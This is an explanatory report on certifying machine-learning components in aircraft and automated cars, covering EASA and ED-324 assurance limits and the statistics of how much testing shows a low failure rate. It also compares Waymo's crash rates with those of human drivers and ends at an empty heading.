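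Model verification therefore relies heavily on testing. The developer measures the trained model's errors on the test set, checks that its answers stay stable when inputs change slightly, and tries adverse conditions such as glare or a dirty lens. The main weakness is that training and test data can share a flaw. If every runway in both sets has a straight road beside it, the model may have learned to look for the road, and the test set will not reveal this. The National Academies committee recommends altering backgrounds and other irrelevant details to expose such shortcuts, and using tools that show which parts of an image influenced the answer. It also says that these tools and the design of test data need to improve.

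During implementation, engineers turn the model into software or hardware that fits the aircraft. They often store the weights in fewer bits to save memory and time. An 8-bit number has 256 possible values, so weights between −1 and 1 are rounded to the nearest of 256 values about 0.008 apart. Together, these small rounding errors can change an answer that was close to the threshold. The conventional checks work again at this stage, because a programmer can trace the new code to a precise description of the trained model.

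Testers then rerun the test set on the equipment that will fly and compare the results with those of the original model. Matching results are good evidence that the conversion did no damage, but they add no evidence that the model can handle conditions missing from the test set. If a poor result leads the developers to retrain the model, the test set has guided their choices and is no longer independent, so they need fresh data for a fair test.

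EASA accepts that the evidence from this process is not yet strong enough for functions whose failure would be most dangerous. For models trained on labelled data, the concept paper excludes components at levels A and B. For models trained to find structure in unlabelled data, it allows only level D.

### The draft standard ED-324/ARP6983

EUROCAE will issue the industry's own standard as ED-324, and SAE will issue it as ARP6983. Its basic unit is the machine-learning constituent, which consists of one or more models and the data processing they need to run, treated as a single item for assurance. This is close to what "learned component" means here. Including the data processing is sensible because a good network can fail when an image is wrongly scaled.

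According to SAE International and EUROCAE, the draft covers only models that learn from labelled examples before release and do not change in operation. Engineers first carry out the usual functional hazard assessment, and they cannot use the standard if that assessment leads to a level above C. This would rule out the emergency lighting controller in Luettig and colleagues' example, which needed level A. For ground systems such as air traffic control, the draft is looser than EASA's paper. On one scale for ground software, where level 1 is the most demanding, the draft allows components at level 2, while EASA's paper allows nothing more demanding than level 3.

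The ceiling limits the damage an unexpected error can do only if engineers have classified the hazard correctly. Boeing classified MCAS as major, which corresponds to level C, and a similar mistake would allow a dangerous learned component to be approved.

The presentation also describes safety in machine learning as "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". Once in service, a model counts as software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. So if the threshold is 99 per cent, a model that misses 1 per cent of its targets is correct. This departs from DO-178C, under which an error that breaks a requirement is a defect however rarely it occurs. The change is probably unavoidable, because no developer can promise that a vision network will never make an error.

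A detector can meet an accuracy threshold even when its errors form a dangerous pattern. Suppose a test set contains 10,000 pedestrians, of whom 100 use wheelchairs. A detector that misses every wheelchair user and nobody else scores 99 per cent and passes. The timing of errors also matters. A car's camera may take 30 images a second, so missing one image in a hundred at random does little harm, but missing 60 in a row means the car fails to detect someone for two seconds, even though the average error rate can be the same.

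Level C also corresponds to a tolerable rate of 10⁻⁵ per flight hour for the aircraft's failure condition. A component that processes ten images a second handles 36,000 an hour. If every wrong answer were dangerous, it could make only about three errors in 10 billion images to stay within that rate, and vision networks are far less accurate than that. Designers therefore have to arrange the system so that a single wrong answer does no harm, and the thresholds can be judged only together with that design.

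Publication of ED-324 has slipped repeatedly. SAE's first ballot ended in April 2025 and produced about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE opened its own consultation that August, and SAE planned a second ballot for March 2026. The target date was 31 December 2025 on an earlier version of EUROCAE's working group page, then June 2026 in the presentation. As of October 2026 the standard is still a draft, and EUROCAE's *WG-114* page gives a target of 31 December 2026. The same page lists supporting information, worked examples and a study of reinforcement learning for June 2027, so the first users may have to apply the standard for six months without them.

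### The gap that the National Academies found

A National Academies committee that looked beyond aviation concluded in 2025 that current learned components fall short of safety-critical standards because their developers cannot guarantee consistent performance across all operating conditions and rely on statistical assumptions that discount rare events.

Part of the cause is that training minimizes average loss. Suppose 1,000 of a million training images show a pedestrian at night in heavy rain. Missing half of these pedestrians adds only 0.05 percentage points to a detector's overall error rate, which a slight improvement on sunny afternoons can easily offset. A safety engineer would be concerned that a car using this detector would miss about half the pedestrians it encounters on nights with heavy rain.

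The committee proposes dividing the operating domain into scenarios, such as turning right across a crosswalk, and setting the required accuracy for each according to the harm an error could do. Developers then collect data and train until they meet every target, and a separate team gathers its own data to verify the result. This would catch the detector that misses wheelchair users if someone had made wheelchair users a scenario. The committee wants the list of scenarios to be exhaustive. That seems feasible for a robot in a warehouse but much less so for a car in a city, where the committee recognises that the surroundings are far less predictable.

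Safety engineers traditionally try to remove as much uncertainty as possible, whereas machine-learning developers have to make systems with imperfect sensors act sensibly despite it. If a car cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead, it should slow down and look again. To do so, it needs a component that gives calibrated probabilities. When the component gives a 99 per cent probability that a pedestrian is heading for one of several places, it should be right in 99 per cent of such cases. Developers can measure calibration on test data, but the result holds in service only if those data resemble what the car will encounter.

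The committee accepts that developers cannot check some of these assumptions before release. For example, they can test whether a component notices unfamiliar objects, but only with objects they have thought to collect. The committee's call for components with verified accuracy throughout the operating domain is therefore best read as a research goal. The same report states that learned perception will never be perfect and that the rest of the system must allow for its errors.

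### European rules in preparation

EASA is now turning its concept papers, which are guidance, into regulation. On 10 November 2025 it published the proposal NPA 2025-07, with three months for comments. According to Unmanned Airspace, the proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning and leaves reinforcement learning and generative AI for later. In Halldale's article *Navigating the Runway*, EASA said it would at first limit how critical an AI system may be and would not permit learning in operation. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to connect this general framework to the rules for each branch of aviation. EASA's conference paper of September 2026 lists only the first proposal among its recent publications.

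EASA released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August (EASA, 2026). It adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (systems that reason with explicit rules) and "advanced automation", in which the human user may be remote or absent. The guidance is moving towards more autonomous systems before developers have shown that they can meet its hardest objectives for simpler ones.

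The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants regulators to certify AI to the same standards as every other aircraft system. Quoted by Halldale, it considers "black box" systems unsuitable for safety-critical roles if people cannot understand or track how they reach decisions. A strict reading of this would exclude most neural networks from those roles. In its 2024 paper, EASA wants developers to open the black box as far as practicable, but accepts that they may not always succeed and that other safeguards may have to cover the remaining risk. The two organizations disagree about whether good test results and safeguards can make up for a lack of understanding. EASA's position is easier to defend at level C, where a failure is unlikely to kill anyone, than at level A.

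NPA 2025-07 also responds to the European Union's AI Act. Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their life. Providers must state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and how they measured its accuracy. Systems must withstand errors and faults as far as possible, for example through backups, and resist attacks such as tampering with the training data. The article contains no figure for acceptable accuracy, so a developer still needs a technical standard or a safety analysis to decide what is appropriate.

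As adopted in 2024, the Act applies these duties directly to high-risk AI in medical devices. For cars and aircraft, it instead requires the European Commission to take them into account when it writes rules for those industries. The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, or in August 2027 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amending law has moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively.

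## How much testing shows how low a failure rate

The AI Act gives no accuracy figure, but a developer who has chosen one must show that the component meets it. The most direct way is to run the component in realistic conditions and count its dangerous failures. For both learned and hand-written software, simple statistics then determine how long the test must last.

### The rule of three

Engineers call each occasion on which a component has to act a demand. If a component fails on each demand with probability p, and the demands are independent, it gets through n demands without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95 per cent confidence that p is below a limit r, the tester chooses n so that a component exactly at the limit would have only a 5 per cent chance of a clean run:

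(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − r) ≈ 3/r

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − r) is about −r when r is small. For a limit of one failure in 1,000 demands, the exact answer is 2,995 demands and the rule gives 3,000. A component that runs continuously with r failures per hour survives t hours with probability e^(−rt), so the same rule applies to hours. Showing a limit of one failure in a billion hours therefore takes about 3 billion failure-free hours, or 342,000 years on a single unit.

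If the component fails once, the test must be long enough that a component whose failure rate is exactly the limit r would have only a 5 per cent chance of failing at most once. If such a component would fail m times on average during the test, then e^(−m)(1 + m) = 0.05, and m is about 4.74. The test therefore has to cover about 4.7/r demands or hours, or 6.3/r if there is a second failure. The tester should also decide the test's length and the number of failures allowed before starting. With a limit of 1 failure in 1,000 demands, a tester who plans for 3,000 demands, sees one failure and carries on to 4,740 gives the component two chances to pass. A component exactly at the limit would then pass about 7.6 per cent of the time instead of 5.

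| Limit | No failures, 95% confidence | One failure, 95% confidence | No failures, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 demands | 3,000 demands | 4,700 demands | 4,600 demands |
| 1 in 10,000 demands | 30,000 demands | 47,000 demands | 46,000 demands |
| 10⁻⁵ per hour | 34 years | 54 years | 53 years |
| 10⁻⁹ per hour | 342,000 years | 542,000 years | 526,000 years |

*Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) tabulates how much failure-free operation is needed to support each safety integrity level in IEC 61508. At 99 per cent confidence the multiplier is 4.6, which is close to the 4.7 for one failure at 95 per cent confidence only by coincidence.

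A hundred units running in parallel could complete the 34 years of testing needed for a limit of 10⁻⁵ per hour in about four months. That limit corresponds to Level C, the highest level that EASA and the draft ED-324 allow for learned airborne components, so their ceiling is roughly where testing before release is still practical.

### Why testing cannot confirm one in a billion

Two papers from 1993 argued that testing cannot show that software meets the lowest failure rates. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993), who worked at NASA, used the example of a system with a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight. Such a system fails on average once in 10 billion hours, so testers would wait 1.14 million years to see a failure with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. Butler and Finelli add that these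 systems are so expensive that testers can rarely run more than ten copies.

Repairing each bug as it appears and extrapolating from the falling failure rate may not make testing practical either. Butler and Finelli applied this extrapolation to data from an earlier experiment on six programs. One program failed on 98 per cent of inputs after the first repair and on 0.08 per cent after the sixth. At that pace it would meet the target after 23 repairs, but the 23rd bug would be so rare that testers would need about 340,000 years to find it. For the other five programs, finding the last bug before meeting the target would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

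By their calculation, testing can still be practical for systems that act rarely and can be tested quickly. If a system receives one input a month and a test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing are enough. This may help with an emergency shutdown system, but not with flight controls, which receive ten or more inputs a second. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, likewise argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. He warns that where they can, a developer who only follows a standard may miss chances to reduce the risk.

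Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached the same conclusion in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* by asking what an observer should believe after a test with no failures. If the observer knows only that a program has run for t hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another s hours without failing is t/(t + s). The program therefore has an even chance of running for another t hours without failing. After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of a million more is about 0.1 per cent.

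Littlewood and Strigini also considered whether a good development process could provide the confidence that testing cannot. Suppose a method has produced n ultra-reliable products in n attempts. An observer with no other knowledge should expect the next attempt to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes out of ten still leave a one-in-twelve chance that the next product falls short. Engineers know something about why their methods work, so the assumption of ignorance is harsh, but Littlewood and Strigini found little quantitative evidence to justify a stronger belief.

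In their retrospective *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) deny that they ever set a fixed limit such as 10⁻⁴ per demand, although many readers had assumed they did. The limit depends on the system and on how much testing its developer can pay for. They also object to others using their argument to claim that standards are right not to require proof of 10⁻⁹ because nobody can provide it. They reply that it is useful to learn before deployment that the grounds for confidence are limited. This seems right, although it doesn't settle whether a regulator should approve an aircraft.

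A system may be much more reliable than its test record can prove. The Airbus A330 and A340 had a single pitch-down event in 28 million flight hours. By the one-failure rule, this shows only that the rate is below about 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, a bound slightly above the limit for a hazardous failure.

### Miles for a self-driving car

Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the same arithmetic to cars in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, a US research organization. In 2013, US traffic crashes killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. Dividing 3 by that rate gives a requirement of 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. If one person died during the test, the requirement would rise to about 435 million miles.

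This would show only that the car's death rate is no higher than the human average. To show that the car is safer, the test has to distinguish two low rates. Kalra and Paddock calculate that if the car's true death rate is 20 per cent below the human one, a test of 5 billion miles has an even chance of demonstrating the difference with 95 per cent confidence. Raising that chance to 80 per cent requires 11 billion miles, which would take the same fleet 518 years. If the car is only 5 per cent safer, the test requires 215 billion miles.

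Less severe events are more common, so testing for them takes less driving. Driving 3.9 million miles with no reported injury would show that the car matches the human injury rate, and detecting a 20 per cent improvement would take 161 million miles. The paper also notes that a non-inferiority test could take fewer miles. For deaths, if the car may be up to 10 per cent worse than human drivers but is really 20 per cent better, the paper's formula gives about 5 billion miles instead of 11 billion.

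*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises these estimates, and similar ones from Mobileye and Volvo, for relying on the Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The criticism hardly affects the estimate of 11 billion miles, because about 99 people would die over that distance, and the 275 million figure does not depend on the bell curve. The problem is serious for very safe cars. For a car 90 per cent safer than human drivers, the RAND formula gives only about 70 million miles, although even a car with a perfect record would need 275 million.

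Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot "drive their way to safety" before release and recommended pilot studies and regulation that adapts to new evidence. Waymo's commercial driverless taxis passed 200 million miles in February 2026, a distance that the test fleet in Kalra and Paddock's analysis would have needed years to cover. But developers get this evidence only after the public has started to share the risk.

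### Starting from a stated belief

A test without failures is more convincing if engineers already had good reason to trust the component. In Bayesian statistics, the analyst expresses that trust as a prior, a probability distribution over all possible failure rates, and updates it with the test results. The analyst can then state directly that, for example, "the rate is below the limit with 95 per cent probability". The rule of three supports only a weaker claim, that a component with a failure rate at or above the limit would rarely have passed the test. However, the Bayesian method requires a complete prior, which few engineers could defend.

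Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a partial statement of prior belief, not a full prior distribution. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) gives the example of an engineer who is 80 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 10⁻³. Infinitely many priors fit that statement, and the method uses the one that leads to the lowest final confidence.

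Suppose the limit is one failure in 1,000 demands, and experience with similar components makes the engineers 80 per cent confident that this one fails no more than once in 10,000. The most pessimistic prior puts the 80 per cent at exactly one in 10,000. It puts the other 20 per cent just above one in 1,000, where an unacceptable component is most likely to survive the test. After n demands without a failure, the confidence that the component meets the limit is

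0.8 × 0.9999ⁿ / (0.8 × 0.9999ⁿ + 0.2 × 0.999ⁿ)

This reaches 95 per cent confidence after 1,731 demands, compared with 2,995 under the ordinary rule. Engineers who start at 90 per cent confidence need 830 demands, while those who start at 50 per cent need about 3,270, so a weak prior does not reduce the amount of testing needed.

The engineers' starting belief must also concern a stricter limit than the one they want to claim. Suppose they are 80 per cent confident only that the component meets the claimed limit of one in 1,000. Under the pessimistic prior, a good component then has a failure rate at the limit, and a bad one has a rate just above it. No test can tell the two apart, so the confidence stays at 80 per cent however long the test runs.

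Analysts first used the method for systems such as nuclear protection software, where they expected no failures. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) extends it to driving software, because AI systems do fail in operation. After a failure, the engineers in the example need a further assumption about how reliable the component could be. Otherwise the pessimistic prior could put their 80 per cent on a perfect component, which the failure would rule out. If they assume that no such component fails less often than once in 100,000 demands, one failure raises the requirement from 1,731 demands to about 6,200, which is more than the 4,740 that the ordinary rule requires.

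Prior confidence could still greatly reduce the testing needed. Engineers who are already 90 per cent confident that a car is at least ten times as safe as human drivers would need about 76 million miles without a death, instead of 275 million, to reach 95 per cent confidence that it is at least as safe as human drivers. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) likewise says that high prior confidence could reduce the testing a car needs to a feasible amount.

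The main weakness is the basis for the 90 per cent, since nobody has measured how much development checks reduce failure rates. Developers of simple hand-written software can sometimes argue that it may contain no faults. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) rules out this argument for driving software because it relies on imperfect machine learning. The method puts the belief behind the 90 per cent in writing, so a regulator can challenge it, but it can't supply evidence for that belief.

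Developers can also build up the evidence in stages. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes confidence bootstrapping, in which a manufacturer releases a few vehicles, uses conservative inference to calculate the probability that they will run without failure over a limited future period, and expands the fleet as safe operation raises that probability. This limits the early risk, but passengers and bystanders still bear it.

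### Error rates from a test set

For a detector that examines single images, each labelled test image is in effect a demand. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) shows that the expected error rate on new images equals the probability of failure on demand in IEC 61508, provided each kind of image is weighted by how often it occurs in use.

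Test sets usually contain some errors, and Hoeffding's inequality gives a limit for any number of them. With n independent test images and a probability δ that the bound fails:

true error rate < measured error rate + √[ln(1/δ) / (2n)]

For 10,000 images and a δ of 5 per cent, the added margin is 1.2 percentage points. A detector that is wrong on 1 per cent of the test images therefore has a true error rate below 2.2 per cent. The margin is inversely proportional to the square root of n, so reducing it to 0.1 points takes about 1.5 million images.

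Hoeffding's inequality gives a needlessly high upper bound when errors are rare, because it allows for the much larger scatter of results near an error rate of 50 per cent. If the detector makes no errors on 10,000 images, the inequality bounds the true error rate at 1.2 per cent, while the rule of three bounds it at 0.03 per cent. If developers try 100 models on the same test set and keep the best, ln(1/δ) becomes ln(100/δ), and the Hoeffding margin grows from 1.2 to 1.9 percentage points.

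Neither calculation depends on the size of the network, because the model was fixed before it was run on the test images. Classical generalisation bounds start from the training images. Training adjusts the weights to fit those images, so the bound has to hold for every set of weights that training could have produced. Large networks can fit even randomly assigned labels, so a perfect training score can come from memorisation alone. A bound that considers only the size of the network and the number of images must allow for this, which is why the earlier example of EASA's bound gave a useless limit of 83 per cent even with a million images. Bensalem and colleagues note that theorists have to work with much simpler models, such as linear ones, to make any analysis possible.

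### Where the assumptions fail

All these calculations assume that the test conditions match those in use. Suppose a detector misses one pedestrian in 10,000 in dry weather and one in 100 in rain. If 1 per cent of the pedestrians in the test appear in rain, the detector misses about one in 5,000 overall. In a city where 20 per cent appear in rain, the same detector misses about one in 480.

Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the mix of inputs must be identical in the test and in use, not just similar. In their example, a particular input switches a program into maintenance mode. The operating records contain no such input, but a new customer's equipment occasionally sends it, and the program then stops performing its safety function. Testers may not know which conditions matter. In another case, a developer assured the assessors that a program did not depend on satellite positioning, but it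 soon stopped working as intended when they switched on a jammer.

Independence fails most obviously with video. A camera that takes 30 images a second records 150 images of a pedestrian who is in view for five seconds, so a test drive past 2,000 such pedestrians produces 300,000 images. If the detector finds the pedestrian in all of them and the tester treats each image as a separate trial, the rule of three gives a miss rate below one in 100,000. But the images of one person are nearly identical, and a detector that finds the person in one will probably find them in the rest. Counting each pedestrian as one trial raises the limit to about one in 670. There may be fewer than 2,000 independent trials if many of those people crossed the same street on the same afternoon.

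Failures also tend to come in runs. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* shows that consecutive failures require more additional testing than the same number of scattered failures. The simple formulas use only the total number of failures, so they give the same result in both cases.

The system must also stay the same throughout the test, as *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* specifies. The RAND fleet would have to drive the same version of its software for 12.5 years, and no developer would leave known faults in place for that long. A repair usually helps, but Littlewood and Strigini point out that it can introduce a new fault, and the possible harm from a bad repair has no upper limit. The same problem arises in insurance, where *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) treats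 each software release as an abrupt change in the risk. Even a fleet that has driven many miles in total may have driven few with one version in one area.

Finally, the 3/n limit on the failure rate assumes that the people or programs checking the results notice every failure. If they catch only 60 per cent of failures, n demands with no recorded failure support a limit of 5/n instead. In a vision test, annotators can miss failures by overlooking the same half-hidden pedestrians as the detector.

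### Components with random outputs

Ladkin and Littlewood restrict their method to programs that always give the same output for the same input. A component whose output varies between runs, such as a language model, has a failure probability for each input, so passing one test is weak evidence that it handles that input reliably. If the component fails on a particular input one time in ten, it has a 90% chance of passing a single test on that input.

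The rule of three applies to each input separately. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the component fails less than once in 100 runs on a given input, a tester needs 299 runs without a failure. A list of 1,000 dangerous situations would take 299,000 runs. In Horace He's experiment, eight of 1,000 answers gave the rarer wording of Feynman's birthplace. At that rate, a tester would have to ask 373 times for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the rarer answer at least once.

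Repeated runs on the same input are less useful for estimating the overall failure rate. A tester who can do 10,000 runs and has plenty of realistic inputs learns more from running 10,000 different inputs once than from running 100 inputs 100 times each, because the smaller set may miss the difficult cases. Developers therefore need a broad test with few repeats and a narrow test with many repeats on the situations where an error would do the most harm.

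### Faster testing in simulation

A simulator can stage rare dangers. Suppose other drivers cut in dangerously close once in 100,000 miles, and an automated car crashes in 1 per cent of these cases. The car has one such crash per 10 million miles, so observing 100 crashes on real roads would take a billion miles. A simulator that stages a cut-in every mile would produce about 100 crashes in 10,000 miles. The tester then multiplies the crash rate per cut-in by the real frequency of cut-ins. This technique is called importance sampling, and here it reduces the driving needed by a factor of 100,000.

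TeraSim, an open-source traffic simulator from the University of Michigan, adds such dangers to simulated traffic. In *TeraSim*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2025) first model ordinary traffic from recordings of real driving, then add adverse events, each with a trigger, a behaviour and a probability. For example, when a simulated driver comes within 20 metres of a car moving at least 5 metres per second slower, the driver may fail to brake. A learned program adjusts how often such events occur, so that the tested car meets more of the dangerous ones. Sun and colleagues say that this makes estimating crash rates 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. At those factors, the 275 million miles from *Driving to Safety* would fall to between 2,750 and 275,000 miles.

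The result is only as accurate as the simulator. If real drivers cut in three times as often as the tester assumed, the real rate of crashes from cut-ins will be about three times the estimate, and running more simulated miles won't correct the error. Simulated camera images may also be easier to interpret than real ones. Sun and colleagues adjust the frequency of adverse events so that the overall accident rate matches real statistics. This is a sensible check, but the overall rate could match even if the simulator produced too many rear-end collisions and too few pedestrians stepping into the road.

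Checking a simulated death rate directly would require the real driving that simulation was meant to avoid. RAND calculated that measuring a rate close to the human one to within 20 per cent takes 8.8 billion real miles. Developers can instead compare the simulator with real driving on common events, such as hard braking and minor collisions, but they then have to assume that a simulator that is accurate for these events is also accurate for fatal crashes. In their 2011 retrospective, Littlewood and Strigini observed that fast computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubt was therefore about the equipment that runs the test and the program that decides whether each answer is correct, rather than the length of the test.

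## Comparing automated driving with human drivers

To decide whether an automated car's failure rate in road tests or simulation is low enough, regulators and manufacturers mostly compare it with a human driver's. The result depends heavily on which human driver they choose and on what they count.

### Which human, on which roads

Before their 2022 report, the Law Commissions of England and Wales and of Scotland, which advise on law reform, consulted on three possible standards. An automated car would have to be as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, or safer overall than the average driver. According to *Automated vehicles* (2026), a British government consultation, everyone who responded wanted automated cars to be safer than human drivers in general but disagreed beyond that. The commissions recommended that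 ministers set the standard.

The average driver's crash rate is easy to measure, because police count crashes and highway agencies estimate total mileage. It is also a fairly low standard, because the average includes everyone who drives drunk, tired or looking at a phone. An attentive driver is a better standard, but nobody records how many miles people drive attentively. If distracted drivers cause 30 per cent of crashes on 10 per cent of the miles, attentive drivers crash at 78 per cent of the average rate. If distracted drivers cause the same share of crashes on 25 per cent of the miles, attentive drivers crash at 93 per cent of the average rate.

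Location affects the comparison even more. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, publishes the human crash rates it uses for comparison. On the streets where its cars drive, human drivers are in 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. A fleet with three injury crashes per million miles would look more dangerous than human drivers in Phoenix but much safer than those in San Francisco.

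The analyst also has to choose which outcome to compare. A fleet soon has enough minor collisions for a statistical test, but automated cars could have fewer of them than human drivers do and still kill more pedestrians. Deaths are too rare to compare quickly, so most studies use injuries or airbag deployments.

Finally, the analyst can count every crash or only those that the automated car caused. Legal fault can take years to settle, and a car that brakes for no reason may contribute to a crash for which the law blames the driver behind. Counting every crash avoids both problems, but it limits the measurable improvement over human drivers. If other people cause half of a human driver's crashes and no driver could have avoided them, even a perfect automated car would have only 50 per cent fewer crashes.

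### Calculating what a careful driver would have done

One method compares the automated car with a mathematical model of a human driver. UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2020 for systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways, models a competent and careful driver. When another vehicle cuts in, the modelled driver perceives a risk once that vehicle has moved 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane. The driver then takes 0.4 seconds to evaluate the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, which builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g (about 7.6 metres per second squared). The automated car should avoid any cut-in collision that this driver would have avoided.

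For example, a car travelling at 60 kilometres per hour meets a vehicle that cuts in at 30. The gap closes at 8.3 metres per second, so it shrinks by 9.6 metres before the modelled driver touches the brake and by another 7 metres before the two speeds match. The driver therefore needs a gap of about 16.5 metres. The automated car is required to avoid the collision if the gap is 20 metres, but not if it is 15. A computer that started to brake after half a second would need only about 11 metres, so it could avoid some collisions that the model does not require it to avoid.

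The calculation also starts too late to capture much of what careful drivers do. Someone passing a queue of stationary traffic often slows down in case a car pulls out. An automated car that kept its speed and then braked quickly could match the model without taking this precaution.

Waymo's own model represents an unimpaired driver who always has their eyes on the conflict. The response time depends on when the situation starts to differ from what the driver expected, and on how quickly evidence of the difference builds up. Waymo's researchers tested the model on reconstructions of fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in which it took the place of a driver responding to someone else's mistake. In their 2022 results, the model avoided 62.5 per cent of the collisions and Waymo's software 75 per cent. The model reduced the risk of serious injury by 84 per cent, and the software by 93 per cent.

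These results suggest that much of the software's advantage comes from attentiveness. The choice of cases also favours the software, because every case was a crash that a real person had failed to avoid, so the set can't include situations that people handle easily and the software gets wrong. Waymo also developed the software, the reference model and the simulation.

### A driving test for machines

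A second method resembles a driving examination. Britain's Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency, which tests learner drivers, has worked with the Vehicle Certification Agency to turn its examiners' assessment framework into a set of competencies for automated vehicles. The agencies intend to use these competencies first for commercial pilot schemes. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, is considering a similar assessment for lane-keeping systems. RDW defines a careful and competent driver as someone who drives well enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners, which is well above average.

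A driving test gives very little statistical evidence. A drive of 40 minutes at 20 miles per hour covers about 13 miles, and by the rule of three a faultless drive shows only that dangerous errors happen less often than about once every four miles. Examiners can license a teenager on so little evidence because they already know a lot about people. A person who recognises a cyclist in sunshine will almost certainly recognise one in drizzle, but a neural network may not. A test for an automated driver therefore has to cover many more situations and vary each of them.

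A test lets the examiner choose the situations. To see how a car behaves beside a fire engine, a tester can put one in the road instead of waiting for a fleet to meet enough of them. In a Consumer Reports survey of US adults (2026), 59 per cent strongly supported a "vision test" for automated vehicles and another 20 per cent somewhat supported it.

### Counting crashes per mile

The third method counts real crashes, and almost all the evidence comes from Waymo. The main peer-reviewed study, by Kusano and colleagues at Waymo (*Traffic Injury Prevention*, 2025), covers driving without anyone at the wheel in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin up to January 2025. The Waymo crashes come from reports that the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) requires companies to file under a standing order. The human crashes come from police records for passenger vehicles in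 the same areas, excluding freeways.

Automated-driving companies must report any contact that causes or allegedly causes damage, whereas human drivers often don't call the police. NHTSA estimates that about 32 per cent of injury crashes go unreported, so the researchers divided the police figure for injury crashes by 0.68, which raises it by 47 per cent. They did not adjust the figures for serious injuries and airbag deployments, because no good estimate of under-reporting exists for airbag crashes. Any unreported human crashes in those categories make Waymo's advantage look smaller than it is.

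The second correction accounts for where in a city the cars drive. If a city's centre has six injury crashes per million miles and its suburbs have two, and people do a quarter of their driving in the centre, their overall rate is three. A taxi fleet that does three-quarters of its driving in the centre should be compared with a human rate of five. Kusano and colleagues calculated such a weighted rate from small map areas.

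A third mistake is to confuse the number of crashes with the number of vehicles involved. When two cars collide, the police record one crash involving two vehicles. Waymo's figures count its own vehicles, so the human figures have to count vehicles too. In 2022, US drivers had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, with 3.3 vehicles involved per million miles. Comparing Waymo's rate with the lower figure would make Waymo look much worse than it is.

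Over 56.7 million miles, Waymo's cars were in 85 per cent fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than expected at the human crash rate (95 per cent confidence interval 39 to 99 per cent). The interval is wide because there were so few of these crashes. The cars were also in 96 per cent fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections (87 to 99 per cent) and 92 per cent fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians. For cyclists and motorcyclists, the reduction was 82 per cent each.

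Waymo's published data now run to the end of June 2026 and include Atlanta. They cover 271.3 million miles, almost four-fifths of which are more recent than the study. The counts below are derived from Waymo's figures. The intervals are calculated here from those counts, treating the human rate as exact, so they may differ slightly from Waymo's own.

| Type of crash | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
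|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Injury, between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | 96% | 94–98% |
| Injury, front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | 48% | 36–58% |

Chance cannot explain differences of this size. Leaving out the correction for unreported crashes lowers the expected number of injury crashes from 1,024 to about 696, and the reduction from 82 to 74 per cent. Comparing Waymo with a safer group of human drivers would reverse the result only if that group's injury crash rate on the same streets were less than a fifth of the average. Sober, attentive people are surely safer than average, but no one has shown that their rate is that low.

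Cars have also improved, and Waymo's are new. The reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo studied insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. Bodily injury claims were 92 per cent lower for Waymo than for the whole driving population and 90 per cent lower than for people driving recent models. The age of the car therefore explains very little of the difference.

Results for single cities need more care. In June, Waymo (2026) reported that its cars had no serious crashes over 5.4 million miles in Atlanta. Human drivers would have had about 1.2 over the same distance, but a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would still have had a 30 per cent chance of having none. In Los Angeles, human drivers would have had about ten serious crashes by the end of June. Waymo had none, which such a fleet would almost never achieve by luck.

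### What critics find missing

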